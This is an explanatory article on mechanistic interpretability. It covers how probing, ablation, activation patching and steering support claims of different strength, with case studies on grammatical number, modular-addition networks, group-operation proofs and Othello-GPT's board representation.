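# Breakthrough results in interpretability: what counts as a genuine advance in understanding a neural network's internals

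## What researchers look for inside a network, and how strong a claim can be

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers write only the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good. The algorithm that results is encoded in those weights, in a form people can't simply read. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to recover this algorithm by working out what the network's internal parts do and how they work together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it.

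MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) includes mechanistic interpretability. The same entry reports that researchers disagree about how far the techniques can go, and that some think large language models are too complicated for anyone ever to understand fully. Whether a particular result counts as a breakthrough depends on exactly what researchers have shown, and describing that precisely requires some specific terms.

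### One prompt, from input to next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that stack many similar layers. Given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a model with good grammar should continue with "are" rather than "is", because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

The model receives the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each word is one token, so there are five positions. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer then reads from the vector at each position and adds to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself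 and carries what one layer adds to later layers unless something removes it.

Each layer has attention heads followed by an MLP layer. The attention heads move information between positions. At the position of "cabinet", a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the residual stream at "cabinet". A head that put most of its weight on "keys" could carry over the fact that the subject is plural. The MLP layer then works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a single number, its activation, from the vector at that position. The activation sets how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed output vector to the stream.

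After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a logit, which scores that token as the next one, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. If the logit of "are" is higher than that of "is", the model has got the grammar right. Because every component adds its output to the stream, the gap between the two logits is a sum with one term per component, leaving aside a rescaling step. Researchers can use these terms to see how much each head or MLP layer directly contributed to favouring "are" over "is".

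### What there is to find

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that some pattern of activation represents. For example, a feature might be that the subject of a sentence is plural. The pattern is often a direction, and the further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out one piece of computation. The working definition in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a sparse part of the network that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. The paper adds that the circuit researchers find depends on how they divide up the network, pick the connections and measure the recovered performance.

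Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads show the same mixing. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many directions that are nearly at right angles, so the features interfere little with each other as long as few are active at once. Researchers still dispute the evidence for superposition.

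### Four things to do to a network

Probing does not change the model. The researcher records the model's activations on many sentences, labels each sentence (for example, by whether its subject is singular or plural), and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations.

The other three operations change the computation while it runs. Ablation switches a component off by replacing its activation with zero, its average, or a value from another input. Makou and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement can change which circuit a researcher recovers for the same model and task.

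Activation patching takes three runs. The clean run uses the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", and the researcher stores every activation. The corrupted run uses "The key to the cabinet". In the third run, the researcher repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run. If the model now shifts towards "are", that component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The researcher can also paste a corrupted activation into a clean run, which tests whether the component was necessary.

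Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, so it doesn't need a second prompt. If a direction represents "plural", adding it should make the network more likely to produce a plural verb.

### Six claims about grammatical number

Each operation supports some claims and not others. From weakest to strongest, the claims are:

1. The information is present in the activations.
2. A component is associated with the output.
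3. Changing the component changes the output.
4. The unmodified model uses it.
5. The listed parts suffice for the behaviour.
6. The account holds for other inputs and other models.

The first four follow a chain from *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026): "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". The last two concern completeness and reach. The list is ordered by ambition, but each item does not strictly require the one before it, since a finding can have reach without being complete. Subject-verb agreement illustrates the differences well because researchers have studied it for years with all of these tools.

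A probe can show that information is **present** in a network's activations. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on BERT, an older transformer that fills a blank in a sentence instead of continuing it. The probes recovered whether nouns and verbs were singular or plural almost perfectly at every layer. At the blank where the verb belonged, they recovered nothing at the input, as expected, and increasingly more over the first seven layers. Presence is a weak claim, because a language model's activations contain nearly everything in the sentence in some form, and a sufficiently complex probe can learn to work out the number by itself.

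Researchers can also show that a component is associated with the model's output. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and split the difference between singular and plural verb logits into a direct contribution from each component. The MLP in layer 13 stood out, and within it a single neuron, number 2069. When its activation is positive, it promotes "are" and "were"; when negative, it promotes "is", "has" and "was". This links the neuron to the model's output, which a probe alone does not do. But the method measures only direct contributions to the logits, so it does not identify the earlier computation that set the neuron's activation or show how the model would behave if the neuron were silent.

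**Changing the signal changes the output.** The same researchers patched one attention head at a time and traced the signal back to head 7 in layer 13. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects fall on opposite sides of a single direction, and neuron 2069 reads along that direction. They then added the direction, which they had found in English sentences, to the head's output on Spanish sentences. This flipped Spanish verbs from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction flipped plural verbs to singular. The model's top predictions other than verbs mostly stayed the same.

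In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) ran a similar experiment on BERT. They found eight directions, in a space of 768 dimensions, that together separate singular from plural subjects. Their edit changes a vector's coordinate λ along each direction to λ − αλ, so α = 1 erases the coordinate and α = 2 flips its sign. When they edited every position at layer 8, BERT went from conjugating 91.7% of verbs correctly to conjugating 84.6% incorrectly, and 25 retrained copies of BERT behaved much the same. The same edit on words other than nouns and verbs did not hurt BERT's predictions of those words, whereas an edit along eight random directions raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, 52.8-fold.

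That is strong evidence that later layers use these directions to represent number, but slightly weaker evidence about what BERT does without intervention. The figures come from α = 5, which moves each coordinate from λ to −4λ, reversing its sign and quadrupling its size. Smaller values of α had similar but weaker effects. Still, a model may respond to an exaggerated signal that plays only a minor part in its normal operation.

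An intervention can also change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the variable it is meant to target. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert favoured one of the wrong options, and looked for a direction that encoded which option the sentence named. In the strongest case, the direction predicted the option very well (R² of 0.95), and editing along it moved the model's output more than editing along a comparable random direction did. But when he scrambled the labels and repeated the fitting procedure, the new direction still reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

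**The unmodified model uses it.** Removing an encoding comes closer to establishing this claim than flipping it does, because removal takes away only what was already there. Lasri and colleagues trained a probe, deleted the direction it found, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe could recover grammatical number. The more information they removed, the more BERT's agreement accuracy fell. Accuracy did not fall when they deleted the verb directions at the noun or the noun directions at the blank. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together also read number almost perfectly, yet deleting its directions at the blank had little effect. So a probe can find an accurate encoding that the model does not rely on.

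The experiment also shows that most of the information about number reaches the blank through other words, rather than through a head copying "plural" straight from "keys". Cutting the direct attention from the blank to the subject reduced BERT's accuracy by only about 10%, while stopping every word from attending to the subject reduced it by up to 40%. Removal and reversal complement each other here, because erasing number can at best leave the model guessing, and only a reversal shows that the opposite value produces the opposite verb. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of this literature, concludes that such interventions go a long way towards showing that language models represent syntactic features, but calls the evidence preliminary.

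**The listed parts suffice.** To test this, researchers keep the proposed circuit, ablate everything else and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Makou and colleagues ran an automatic circuit finder on agreement in five small open models from the Pythia family, using words of different frequency. The circuits differed between rare and common words, but each broadly worked on the others' words, and a core that most of them shared recovered nearly all of their accuracy in every model. Several sets of parts can therefore pass the same test, so passing it doesn't show that a circuit is the only one for agreement. The test can also be too easy. On a copying task, the same researchers found that scores rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept all the outgoing connections of the chosen components instead of only those in the circuit.

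**The result holds elsewhere.** Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a head with the same role in Gemma 7B and another in Gemma 2 2B, though in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully switched Spanish verbs only from plural to singular. They acknowledged that two languages and one model family were too few to settle the question. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied 29 languages and five model families. For each language they patched every attention head and measured how much this restored the correct verb form, then compared the resulting maps between languages within the same model. The maps were similar among languages whose verbs change with the subject, and much less similar for languages such as Chinese, whose verbs do not. English fell in between, and was closer to the first group when its verbs take "-s".

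This is partial sharing, and the test conditions made it easier to find. Gidi and colleagues used one fixed prompt about conjugating a verb and kept only cases that the model got right. Their maps show where agreement happens, but not whether all these models have a single direction for grammatical number like the one in Gemma.

BERT and the Gemma models represent grammatical number in the fairly demanding sense that a small set of directions encodes it and the verb form depends on those directions. For language models in general, the evidence supports a looser claim about overlapping mechanisms.

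### Three meanings of "breakthrough"

Few people would call the agreement results a breakthrough, even though their evidence is about as strong as any in the field. Nobody was surprised that a model with good grammar keeps track of plurals, and one head plus a few neurons is a tiny share of even a small model. The novelty of a finding, the strength of its evidence and the share of the model it covers are separate matters, and a result can do well on any one of them and badly on the others.

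Public praise tends not to separate how well a finding has been tested from how much of the model it covers. MIT Technology Review describes the field's aim as mapping the key features and pathways across an entire model, which is a goal about coverage. Its examples include features for Michael Jordan and the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude. Finding such features was new, but we learn little from that about how well each one has held up under tests like those above, and less about the rest of the model. The most pessimistic figure on coverage comes from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote in 2026 that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, as *Media Monitor* (2026) relays. It is hard to say what that is a percentage of. Even if he is off by a factor of a hundred, the explained share of a leading model is under 1%, and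 anyone who wants to explain a whole network has to start with much smaller ones.

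## Small networks whose whole algorithm has been worked out

In the best-known example, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The inputs run from 0 to 112, so there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They trained the network on 30% of these, and it ended up almost always right on the rest. They set out to recover its whole algorithm, with every possible input available and only 4 attention heads and 512 neurons to study.

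### Addition as rotation

The numbers 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which automatically gives the remainder after division by 113, because a full turn leads back to the start. For 50 + 80 = 130, the hand goes round once and stops at 17.

The network uses several such circles. On circle k, moving from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn, an angle of θ = 2πk/113. The number k is the circle's frequency. The computation has three steps:

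1. The lookup table turns a into cos(θa) and sin(θa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these into cos(θ(a+b)) and sin(θ(a+b)). The rule for the cosine is cos(θ(a+b)) = cos(θa)cos(θb) − sin(θa)sin(θb), and there is a similar one for the sine.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(θ(a+b−c)). Adding up these scores over all the frequencies gives the logit of c.

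Step 2 requires multiplying one wave by another, which attention is well suited to do. A head's attention weight on a position varies as a wave in the inputs, and it multiplies the information the head carries over from that position, which is also a wave. Two of the four heads multiply waves this way, and the other two mostly amplify them.

The cosine in step 3 equals 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the correct answer gets the top score at every frequency. One frequency would therefore be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 1, the wrong answer 18 scores 0.998 against 1 for 17. With k = 14, 18 drops to 0.71, but the near-tie has only moved elsewhere. Eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn, so 25 now scores 0.998. Every single frequency has a near-tie somewhere, because 113 is prime. Different frequencies have them in different places, so adding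 several together separates the right answer from all the rest. This network uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights for the five (the real ones differ somewhat), the scores for 50 + 80 are:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
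| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer does better than 33, which still gets only about half the score of 17.

### The evidence for the formula

Periodic patterns appear throughout the network, although nothing in the training procedure requires them. Only six of the 56 frequencies that the lookup table could contain have a noticeable size, and later parts of the network use five of those. The attention weights and the neurons' activations are also periodic. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in each one's activation.

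The weights also fit the algorithm. The matrix that turns neuron activations into 113 logits could use up to 113 independent directions, but it uses about ten, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. The rest is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each of these directions, the cosine or sine of θ(a+b) explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations. The complete formula, with one fitted weight per frequency, explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

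The other 5% could still have been doing something important, so Nanda and colleagues ran ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits sharply raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the unexplained remainder looks like slightly harmful noise. When they removed the ten directions from the neuron activations, the network did worse than random guessing. This is good evidence that the listed parts suffice for the behaviour, and it covers every question the network had not seen in training, which would be impossible for a language model.

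Four retrained copies of the network used the same algorithm with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31.

The explanation also accounted for grokking, in which networks like this one memorise their training examples early on but only much later, and quite suddenly, start to answer new questions correctly. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network relies on, so they could go back through training and measure its performance with only those frequencies and with them removed. The wave mechanism grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while performance on new questions was still poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

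Even so, the phrase "fully reverse engineer" in the paper's abstract was a little too strong. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the analysis showed that the outputs of the MLP layer's neurons fit the formula, but not how the neurons produce them. The 2024 paper argues that the layer performs numerical integration, in which many neurons together approximate the area under a curve, as a row of thin strips would.

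### A second algorithm for the same sum

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. One network, with standard attention, used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues named the Clock. In another, they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally. This network also arranged the numbers in circles and reached perfect accuracy, but it could not multiply waves through attention.

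It averages the two points instead. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 4, which have the same sum. The midpoint between 7 and 11, whose sum is also 6 on a clock, lies on the same line but on the far side of the centre. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, ignoring the side. That takes an absolute value, which is easy to build from neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm, because it divides the inside of the circle into slices. Its score for an answer c is

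|cos(θ(a−b)/2)| · cos(θ(a+b−c)),

with θ = 2πk/59. The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks towards zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, where the method breaks down: 1 and 7 average to the centre of the clock face, and so do 2 and 8, though their sums differ. The network makes up for this by using several circles. With only one, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

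When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle of this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the Clock might well have taken 75% as decent support for it.

"The Clock and the Pizza" then varied how much of the standard attention a network kept, and found a sharp switch from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock as the share rose. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular arrangement, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The account of the original network still held, but it described far fewer networks than one might have assumed.

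Some of that reach may be recoverable at a more abstract level. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. Each remainder narrows the candidates to an evenly spaced set, and only one candidate is in both sets. In the table above, frequency 14 leaves both 17 and 25 as strong candidates, and frequency 35 eliminates 25. The theory assumes that each neuron computes roughly one sine wave, which the researchers checked in networks of one to four layers. It predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments agreed. Whether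 Clock and Pizza count as two algorithms or one therefore depends on how detailed the description is. Editing a network would require the detailed description, though the abstract one may be more useful for predicting what the next network will do.

Researchers can easily miss a network's algorithm if they analyze it the wrong way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113 does so by adding exponents. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, the transformer shows a few clean frequencies. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had previously seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for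 addition. The paper attributes that impression to the wrong choice of waves.

### Two accounts of one permutation network

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members under which every combination can be undone. The 120 ways of reordering five items also form a group, where combining two means carrying out one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with a single hidden layer on this group and others, and proposed that the rotation idea also applies to other groups. They proposed that the network stores a matrix for each member of the group, multiplies two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations. For the reorderings of five items, two patterns predicted by the theory explained 84.8% of the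 variance in the logits, and removing the rest did not change the loss.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and architecture but came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that take only a few distinct values, each shared by a family of reorderings called a coset, such as all those that put a particular item in a particular place. A typical neuron adds a number that depends on the first reordering to one that depends on the second. The two numbers cancel when the combined reordering puts, say, item 1 in place 5, so an active neuron rules out that placement. Twenty-five tests of this kind are enough to identify the answer.

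Stander and colleagues could not find the matrix multiplication in the network, except in a trivial one-dimensional case, and they argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account just as well. When they flipped the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons, accuracy fell to 0%. It stayed at 100% when they flipped both, as expected if the network relies on the two contributions cancelling each other. In their most striking test, they replaced the neurons' usual rule, which turns negative values into zero, with an absolute value. On the coset account, this should help because the usual rule discards useful information, while the matrix account gives no reason to expect an improvement. The change did lower the loss.

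### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Both groups had supported their accounts with good fits and ablations, so deciding between the accounts took a stricter test. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) had proposed using an explanation to prove that the network is accurate. Running a small network on every input also proves its accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and no understanding. A correct explanation should allow shortcuts. Because the proof must hold in the worst case, it has to assume that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover reduces accuracy as much as possible. An explanation scores well if the proof is short and the accuracy it guarantees is close to the true figure.

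They tried this on transformers with one attention head and no MLP layer, trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is simple. The head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to. The averages over 151 trained networks were:

| Proof | What it checks | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
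| Brute force | Every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The worst case in whole groups of such sequences | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs only the part of the explanation that covers how the network divides into separate paths and which of these matter. It gives up less than five percentage points of accuracy for a proof about four million times shorter. The sub-cubic proof relies on the whole explanation, which is only approximately true of the weights, so its guarantee is much weaker. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

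Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then applied the method to the permutation dispute. They trained 100 networks on the reorderings of five items. Their proof based on the coset account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of them. They could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it leaves the neurons' computation as a black box. In their view, both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. Their own account joins the two descriptions and adds this missing structure. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time brute force takes.

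The new account also guaranteed nothing for most of the other networks. Wu and colleagues examined these failures and found that many of the networks did depart from their description, which counts in favour of the method. But a poor guarantee does not refute an explanation, since the proof may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, and got results in the same direction. The interventions could have shown that an account was wrong, but passing them was only weak evidence for it. After three papers on a network with a single hidden layer, researchers could claim to understand about half of the trained copies.

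### Checking every step

A proof of accuracy concerns the network's final answers. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also want the intermediate steps to match. They treat an explanation as a program with as many steps as the network has stages, along with a way of translating between the program's values and the network's activations. They then set four conditions, which they call axioms:

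- When the program runs from the start up to any step, its result matches the network's state at that stage.
- Each step also matches when it starts from the network's own previous state.
- Replacing the network's computation up to any stage with the program's leaves the final answer unchanged.
- Replacing a single stage leaves it unchanged too.

Each condition's score, ε, is the share of inputs on which it fails. Some conditions cover whole runs because small errors in single steps can add up. Palumbo and colleagues note that the original study of addition modulo 113 tested steps one at a time but never in sequence.

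The addition algorithm passed all four conditions with no mismatches, giving an upper bound on ε of 0.000335. This depended on a lenient comparison for the middle step, which contains the neurons that the original analysis had left unexplained. Two states counted as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. When the researchers compared the values themselves, rounded to one decimal place, ε for that step rose to 1, the worst possible score. The algorithm therefore captures how the network's intermediate values affect the answer, but it doesn't reproduce the values themselves.

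In their second test case, the explanation that better matched the network's internal state was worse at predicting its output. They trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether short logical formulas with five true-or-false variables can be satisfied. The first layer parses the formula into clauses. In the second, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular true-or-false assignments satisfy, and the network answers yes if any of these neurons is strongly active. A simple description of what each neuron responds to failed to match the internal state on 31% of formulas, and a more complicated one on 18%. But the simple description got the final answer wrong on only 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the complicated one.

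### What stands in the way of larger models

These studies had advantages that researchers lack when studying language models, so a clean result on addition is little evidence of whether a language model contains anything as tidy. Stander and colleagues had access to every possible input, a complete mathematical basis for describing what the network computes, and a fairly small network, and they still found the work hard. The tasks also have exact right answers, which compact proofs require, but nobody has a formula for the right next word. Nanda and colleagues note that their network solves its task with a single circuit, whereas larger models use many circuits for much harder tasks.

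Compact proofs face a further obstacle, which Gross and colleagues ran into within a single attention head. They slightly simplified each of several matrices and then had to assume that the small errors would combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. In practice such errors mostly cancel out, but there may be no short explanation of why they do. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

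Recent work has moved to deeper networks and new tasks more than to realistic models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the main obstacle to scaling as the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand. It proposes building them from a sparse crosscoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of features shared across layers. One attention circuit that the paper examines still had no formal proof in June 2026.

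## Reading information out of activations, and the controls it needs

Othello-GPT falls between the addition networks and real language models. It is a transformer with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters, and nobody has worked out its whole algorithm. But it predicts moves in a board game with exact rules, so researchers can check what they read from its activations against the true position. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it only on lists of moves and looked for a representation of the board in its activations.

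### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves doesn't show the position directly. The network received each move as one of 60 tokens. Nothing in its input indicated that the tokens were squares on a grid or that the discs had colours.

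Li and colleagues trained one copy of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-play copy, 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained one. Memorisation can't explain the low error rates, because the network still made only 0.02% errors when retrained without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all games.

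They then trained probes to report whether each square was empty, black or white. One kind of probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is the control. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, and a probe on random weights does better than that. It probably detects which squares have discs on them, because that follows directly from the list of moves and random weights don't destroy it. Identifying the occupied squares and guessing their colours at random would give an error rate of about 24%. The control is also evidence that the nonlinear probe didn't work out the colours by itself. If it could,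 it should have done so on the untrained network too, but there it did barely better than the linear probe.

Li and colleagues edited this information to test whether the network uses it. They took an unfinished game, picked a square, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, since those layers would otherwise restore the old position. If the edited board had, say, nine legal moves, they compared these with the network's top nine predictions and counted the mismatches. The average was 0.12 mismatches per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive because the training games contained no such boards.

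The study became a milestone because of a dispute about language models. Some researchers had argued that a network trained to predict the next word could only learn "surface statistics", meaning correlations with no model of whatever produced the text. Othello-GPT was a clear small-scale counterexample, because it had learned from sequences alone and its predictions depended on an internal record of the board. This doesn't show that language models build a similar record of the world people write about, and Li and colleagues left that question for later work.

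### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly because the linear probes had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels had caused the failure. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy when they labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, compared with about 75% when they used "black", "white" and "empty".

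The two codings contain the same information if you know whose turn it is. But "mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones, and a linear probe can't make that switch. A nonlinear probe can, so the 2022 probe was doing a small part of the computation itself.

The simpler description also simplified editing. Adding one vector per layer to push a square from "yours" to "mine" left 0.10 errors per case, about the same as the earlier method, and erasing a disc by pushing its square towards "empty" left 0.02. The researchers also traced part of the computation, such as attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, and found a further set of directions for the discs that the latest move flipped.

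They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes has the right list of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its board is complete. This happens more often as the game goes on. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder rule may be enough towards the end. Editing the network's board still changes its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it uses the board and a cruder rule in parallel.

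### How coherent are the rules?

A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

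They therefore proposed two tests on longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the network should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should pick out the continuations that are legal after only one of them. Transformers trained on directions from Manhattan taxi rides did badly on these tests, although they almost always proposed a possible turn and their activations appeared to encode the car's location. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' outputs contained physically impossible streets, and route planning broke down when the researchers added detours.

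*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Othello network trained on random games passed the coherence tests, while the one trained on championship games failed. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) adds that the championship network accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small share of this network's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A nonlinear probe could still read the board from the same network with an error of 9.4%, compared with 25.4% for the control, so beating a control doesn't establish how well a network handles what it represents.

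Even the random-play network gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues added up this probability, a stricter measure than checking the top prediction, and found that it stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. They also trained linear probes that separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules. They did not edit the directions these probes found, so the result shows only that the information is present.

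"Agentic Large Language Models" distinguishes two senses of "world model". In the weak sense, one can decode the state of the world from the activations. In the strong sense, the representation must also be coherent, affect the output and work in new situations. Othello-GPT trained on random games comes close to the strong sense, but most of the evidence for world models in large language models concerns the weak one.

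### Random labels

Researchers can also measure directly how much a probe works out by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as on their materials. Their control measures the skill separately. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might be an adverb wherever it occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. It can succeed only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is then

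selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that reached similar accuracy, which is a reason to prefer them when both work.

Selectivity also has problems. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task, which gives each word a random label, is too unlike the real one. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible strategy is to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the worst of the compared probes by selectivity, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that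 the network's activations can't help predict random labels, since they do help if they preserve each word's identity.

A control is more informative when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave all activations at the same position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can do using only position. Another shuffled the true labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they were using information besides position.

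### Random weights

Unlike random labels, which test the probe, random weights test whether the finding depends on anything the network learned. The best-known use of this control concerned saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the requirement that different weights must produce a different explanation. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, a gradient-based explanation is the pair (w₁, w₂), so it changes when the weights do. The researchers randomised the weights of trained classifiers, either all at once or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after.

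The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose maps do not depend on the network's weights or its training data. These maps can look convincing because they outline the object in the picture. If the outline remains after everything the network learned has been removed, it must come from the picture and the method.

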